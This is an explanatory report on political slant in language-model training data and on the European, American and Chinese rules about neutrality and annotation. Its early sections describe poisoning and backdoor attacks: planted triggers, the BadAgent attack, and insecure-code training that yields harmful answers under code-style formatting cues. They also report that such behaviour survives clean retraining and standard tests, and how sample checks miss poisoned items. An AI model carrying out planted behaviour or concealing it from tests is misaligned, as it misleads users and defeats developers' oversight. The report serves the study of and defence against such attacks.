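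The number of defensive triggers also matters greatly. On a smaller model, four triggers cut the insult attacks' success rate to 0.5% or less, but six left it between 39% and 97%. A developer who doesn't know the attack can't easily check which number works. The defence needs a trigger to merge with, so it offers no obvious help against annotators who lean one way on every subject.

### Does later training remove a planted behaviour?

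Further training on clean answers often leaves a planted behaviour in place. When Kim and Lee trained the poisoned models on 128 clean examples without the rest of their defence, the attack success rate stayed above 50% in 11 of the 16 cases. Li and colleagues report that BadAgent, an attack on AI agents, was almost as successful after further training on clean data as before it.

Training on more clean data doesn't necessarily remove the effect of bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave harmful answers when a request contained cues from the code data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

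Later training is more likely to work if it directly opposes the planted behaviour, as it did in the test by Souly and colleagues, who knew what they had planted. A developer rarely knows what trigger has been planted, but can measure a general political lean and write examples to counter it.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* does this with reinforcement learning. The method rewards Qwen3-14B for answers that the judge model places midway between a left-wing and a right-wing reference text on the scale described earlier. It multiplies this balance reward by a helpfulness reward, because the model could otherwise score well by giving vague answers. About half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts teach balance, and the rest teach the model to be equally helpful on political requests from either side.

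The model answered matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. Its score for treating the two sides evenly in tone and framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its average helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. On a separate test of whether a model helps or refuses both political sides equally, its score rose from 82% to 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged the main tests, so the model had not simply learned to produce answers that one judge scores highly.

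The developer doesn't need to know which way the model leans, but has to choose the subjects and the reference texts. All the subjects come from American and Western politics, and any unevenness in the reference texts carries over to the model. The researchers corrected a lean the model already had and did not test the method on planted slant or triggers. The study is still the best evidence that later training can reduce a political slant without making the model evasive. A simpler alternative, adding Anthropic's published instruction to be even-handed to Claude models, made their treatment of the two sides more equal but reduced helpfulness by about as much.

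### Release, monitoring and rollback

Before release, a developer can compare the new model with the previous version. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) recommends giving the same prompts to a tuned model and its original, so that the difference between their answers shows any ideological change from the tuning. This comparison would not reveal a slant that both versions share. The developer would need answers to about 1,560 different questions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in left-leaning answers from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level.

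Test questions should also imitate the training data. When insecure code made up 20% of the training mixture, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were harmful when the instructions asked for code-like formatting. A company that has bought workplace advice to train a model on should therefore ask some political questions in the form of workplace problems.

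After release, monitoring covers requests that the developer didn't think to test. If a chatbot gives a million answers a day and one in 1,000 concerns Joe Biden, a developer that checks a random 1% of all answers will see about 70 on Biden in a week. The attack by Yan and colleagues made 26% of such answers negative, which would be about 18 of the 70. That would stand out if the previous version had given none. But a slant present before monitoring began would cause no sudden change. The developer also has to read or automatically classify users' conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

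If monitoring reveals a problem, the developer can quickly limit the damage by going back to an earlier version of the model, but users lose any improvements made since. This works only if the earlier version wasn't trained on the same bad data, so the developer needs records of which dataset version went into each model. Going back doesn't remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, or repair other companies' models that were trained on the faulty model's answers.

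## Who decides what counts as slant, and what do laws and standards require?

To correct a slant, a developer has to decide what an unslanted set of answers would look like, and people disagree about that. Companies have mostly made the decision themselves, but governments now influence it too. The United States sets conditions on the AI its agencies buy, China requires annotators to apply political criteria, and the European Union relies mainly on rules about disclosure and discrimination.

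### Five standards applied to gun laws

Suppose 60% of Americans favour stricter gun laws, and a developer wants 100 training answers on whether the United States should have them. The rival standards would lead to very different datasets.

| Standard | What the 100 answers would contain |
|---|---|
| Equal space for both sides | 50 answers in favour and 50 against, or 100 that give each side the same space |
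| Views in proportion to the population | 60 answers in favour and 40 against |
| Agreement with expert evidence | 100 answers that report what researchers know about the effects of each law |
| Declining to take sides | 100 answers that describe the dispute and offer no opinion |
| Open documentation | Any mix, with a published account of its contents and authors |

Equal space is the easiest of these to check, and it exposes a user to arguments they might not have looked for. But the developer has to decide what the two sides are. Background checks look like a moderate compromise if the choice is between a handgun ban and current law, but like an extreme if it is between background checks and the repeal of all controls. A balanced dataset also doesn't guarantee balanced answers. A model trained on 50 one-sided answers in each direction may argue for a different side each time, so that no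 user gets a balanced answer.

Matching the population has democratic appeal because neither a company nor a group of experts can overrule the public. Surveys provide the proportions, but these depend on the question asked and on whose opinions count. Most Americans want background checks on all gun sales, while far fewer would ban handguns. If 60% of a chatbot's users live in a country where half the public favours stricter gun laws, and 40% live in one where 80% does, the combined figure is 62%, which describes neither country. Popular beliefs about factual questions may also be wrong.

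Expert evidence works best on factual questions. Few people would want a model to support the claim that vaccines cause autism in half its answers. Researchers can also estimate whether a waiting period for gun purchases reduces suicides, but their estimate can't determine how many prevented deaths would justify restricting gun owners. The choice of experts also matters, since an epidemiologist and a constitutional lawyer will probably consider different facts important.

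A model that declines to take sides leaves that judgement to the user, and its developer avoids using a popular product to influence elections. But the model still has to choose which facts to include when it describes the dispute. Either of the two accurate answers about gun laws given earlier could offer no opinion and still be slanted. The developer must also decide which questions are contested, because a model that declines to give a view on vaccine safety treats a well-supported finding as a matter of opinion.

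Ceron and colleagues argue that developers can't reach full neutrality. Giving every opinion an equal opportunity could mean including defences of Nazism, which might violate constitutions or human rights. They want the composition of training data to be documented and legible, so that others can audit a model and trace its behaviour to its causes. They don't ask developers to equalise the left-leaning and right-leaning documents they counted. They also suggest that policymakers could require developers to explain particular choices in selecting data.

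This argument has a practical advantage, because people who disagree about gun laws can still agree on who wrote the answers and what instructions the writers had. It works less well for political content, because someone has to label answers as left-leaning or right-leaning before a count can be published, and people who disagree about neutrality will also disagree about the labels. Documentation also doesn't help a user who receives a one-sided answer and never reads the documents. It is more useful to researchers, regulators and companies choosing a model, who have the time to use it.

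Ceron and colleagues' objection to equal space is strong against the claim that every opinion deserves the same treatment, but weaker against more modest aims, such as treating the main parties' positions with equal care, which wouldn't require including Nazism.

### European duties on disclosure, bias and poisoning

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the documentation standard. Under Article 53, companies that place general-purpose models on the European market must use the European Commission's template to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market by then. The summary covers instruction data as well as pretraining text, but it describes sources only in general terms. A company doesn't have to report its data's political balance, the make-up of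 its annotation workforce or the guidelines it gave annotators. The Commission has had the power to fine companies for breaches only since August 2026, so there has been little time for enforcement.

The Act's duties on bias and poisoning are stricter but apply to fewer systems. Articles 10 and 15 bind providers of high-risk systems, which include those used to select job applicants and those intended to influence how people vote. A general chatbot that answers a question about gun laws is not normally high-risk.

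Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against those biases. It doesn't mention political slant, so a provider would have to act on it only if it was likely to have one of these effects. The article also lists annotation among the practices that providers must manage. This requirement affects contractors indirectly, because the provider is responsible for the data they supply.

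Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate" but doesn't prescribe a test or a maximum attack success rate. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance and keep technical documentation that authorities can inspect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Authorities therefore can't enforce either article yet.

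The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more detailed guidance on poisoning in the 2025 edition of its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2). The report classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and access, and describes known defences and their limits. The guidance is voluntary for developers and their contractors, and NIST doesn't certify compliance. It is useful for deciding how to protect a dataset, but it sets no political standard for judging whether the dataset is slanted.

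### American rules for what the government buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

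The order thus combines two standards, following expert evidence and declining to take sides, and adds an exception for disclosure. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can meet the second condition by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), its specifications or its evaluations.

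The word "intentionally" affects how the rule applies to instruction data. A secret guideline telling annotators to favour or oppose gun control would appear to break the rule. The rule is harder to apply when annotators share a political lean but weren't told to favour anything, since the developer didn't intend the result. The same is true when a company buys slanted answers without a political aim, as could happen with the workplace advice that Graham and colleagues tested.

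Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) to tell agencies how to apply the order. The guidance binds agencies, which pass the requirements on to vendors through contracts. It doesn't cover national security systems, though it encourages their operators to follow it where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

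Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, resources for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency may also request more:

- an account of training after pretraining that affects factual accuracy
- the results of tests for bias, such as matching prompts on political topics
- any training or development that took place outside the United States, and in which country
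- any changes made to comply with another government's regulations

The guidance never mentions annotators. The question about work abroad could reveal overseas annotation only if an agency chose to ask it and the vendor took "development" to include annotation. An agency could learn how a model responds to matching requests from the left and right without learning who wrote the answers the model was trained on.

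A vendor might also comply without changing its instruction data, by giving the government's version of a chatbot a system prompt with an instruction to be neutral. That may be enough for an agency's purposes, but any slant in the underlying model would remain for other customers.

If a vendor doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the system out of use. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, doubts that this threat has had much effect. She points out that vendors evaluate their own models, that the guidance includes no request for their data sources, and that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most leading developers already had contracts. xAI's ran for 18 months from September 2025 and cost $0.42 per agency.

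Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, belonged to a coalition that had warned the budget office that buying Grok violated the order. The coalition cited Grok answers that repeated conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. According to Hickok, the administration had taken no action as of March 2026 and was still expanding its use of Grok. She is an advocate in this dispute, but the weaknesses she identifies in the guidance are visible in its text.

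The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has proposed a contract clause with a wider reach. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), its requirements would pass down the whole supply chain, to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that may have no contract with the government. A March draft would have required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system followed the principles. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June version removes this qualification, so contractors would have to ensure that the system followed them. Some of the companies affected might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

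It is unclear whether a firm that only sells training answers to a developer would count as one of these service providers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that models would have to be "developed and monitored" in line with the principles, so developers would have a reason to pass the requirement on to such firms either way. Comments on the proposal were due by 3 August 2026.

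### Chinese criteria for annotators

China's rules deal with annotators much more directly. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer such services to the public in China. Generated content must uphold "socialist core values", and companies must write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of their work.

Two national standards, both in force since 1 November 2025, add detail. Their GB/T designation means they are recommended, not mandatory, but companies have good reason to follow them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is intended to support the official filing and testing of services that can shape public opinion. It lists 31 types of risk. The first group, content that violates socialist core values, includes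 incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, individual rights and unreliable answers.

Annotators must pass an assessment before starting work and must retrain periodically. They can't review their own annotations. Annotation rules for ordinary tasks must lead to data that is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse, while those for safety data should cover all 31 risks. If a sample from a batch of ordinary data contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company must discard the whole batch. A company that buys training data must review the supplier's commitments on the data's source, quality and safety, and can't use the data if the supplier won't provide them.

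To meet this standard, a model has to discuss sensitive subjects, including politics, within limits set by the state. It must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that try to draw out prohibited content, but answer all others. Assessors test this with at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". In a separate test, at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all the listed risks.

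The second standard, GB/T 45674-2025, covers data annotation. The contents page of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) lists requirements for annotation platforms, annotation rules and the training, assignment and management of staff. The agency's earlier draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), applied directly to the people and organisations that run annotation work, so it would have covered contractors as well as developers. It also proposed that at least 30% of fine-tuning annotations concern safety. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published its translation of the draft in October 2025, it had not seen a public copy of the final text, so the draft's figures can't be taken as the current rules.

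These rules address both kinds of slant to some extent, but their checks are better suited to finding prohibited content than poisoning. The safety standard calls for companies to inspect models regularly for backdoors and repair any they find, for instance by fine-tuning. In experiments described earlier, however, clean fine-tuning often left a backdoor in place. For training data, the standard suggests that people review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and that at least 96% should pass. If 90 examples in a dataset of 100,000 were poisoned, a sample of 4,000 would contain only three or four of them on average. Even if the reviewers recognised them all, the dataset would pass, because the limit allows 160 failures.

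A companion standard requires records of where data came from. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* lists source information, web addresses and the names of datasets and organisations among the required metadata. Keeping such records would help a company trace bad data, but Ceron and colleagues want them published as well.

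CSET considers it unclear how well China can enforce the stricter measures in its safety standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

China's political criteria may also affect models made elsewhere. Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the safety standard, and Alibaba's Qwen3 generated many of the preferred answers in the training data for Olmo 3. This doesn't show that the criteria influenced those answers, most of which had nothing to do with politics. But a developer who trains on answers from another company's model may end up with a model shaped by rules that don't apply in the developer's own country.

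### Rules that impose a slant, and companies that choose one

China's standard shows most clearly how a rule about acceptable data can impose a political position. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* describes an earlier draft as focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable. This includes hate speech and defamation, which many other governments also restrict, and criticism of the party's monopoly on power. An annotator who carefully follows such a rule produces slanted data, which will then pass a test based on the same rule.

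The American order raises a similar worry, though it applies only to federal purchases and leaves companies free to sell other models to the public. It names just one ideology and includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with it. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said at the signing that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A vendor could reasonably conclude that an agency would look harder for left-wing slant than for right-wing. Brookings asks what freedom from such dogmas means in practice, since it surely can't mean that an algorithm must favour discrimination.

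The order's defenders can answer that models lean left on most tests, so a rule against slant will affect left-wing slant more. They can also point to the wording, which bans hidden partisan judgements of any kind. Vought's guidance repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", so it reads as more even-handed than the order. But the order still contains those words, and according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the March draft of the procurement clause named DEI again. Under that draft, the government would also have judged whether a system complied and could have suspended it until satisfied, which would have given the people applying the rule wide discretion over what counts as a dogma.

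Without such rules, the decision stays with a few developers. Hickok quotes the government as saying that it does not "have guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers" for models on its shared platform. Private customers usually have even less influence. A company can change its annotators' instructions without announcing it, and the public learned about xAI's and Apple's guidelines only through journalists.

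Competition gives users some protection, because someone who dislikes one chatbot's politics can choose another. This protection is weaker when several products are trained on answers from the same company. Users who choose by politics may also push chatbots further apart politically, as in the experiments by Törnberg and colleagues.

Requiring companies to publish their annotation guidelines and name the models that wrote their training answers would limit this power without making a government the judge of neutrality. Regulators would still need access to internal records to check that annotators used the published guidelines. The European summary doesn't require companies to publish these guidelines, the American guidance doesn't mention them, and the Chinese safety standard requires companies to have them but not to publish them.
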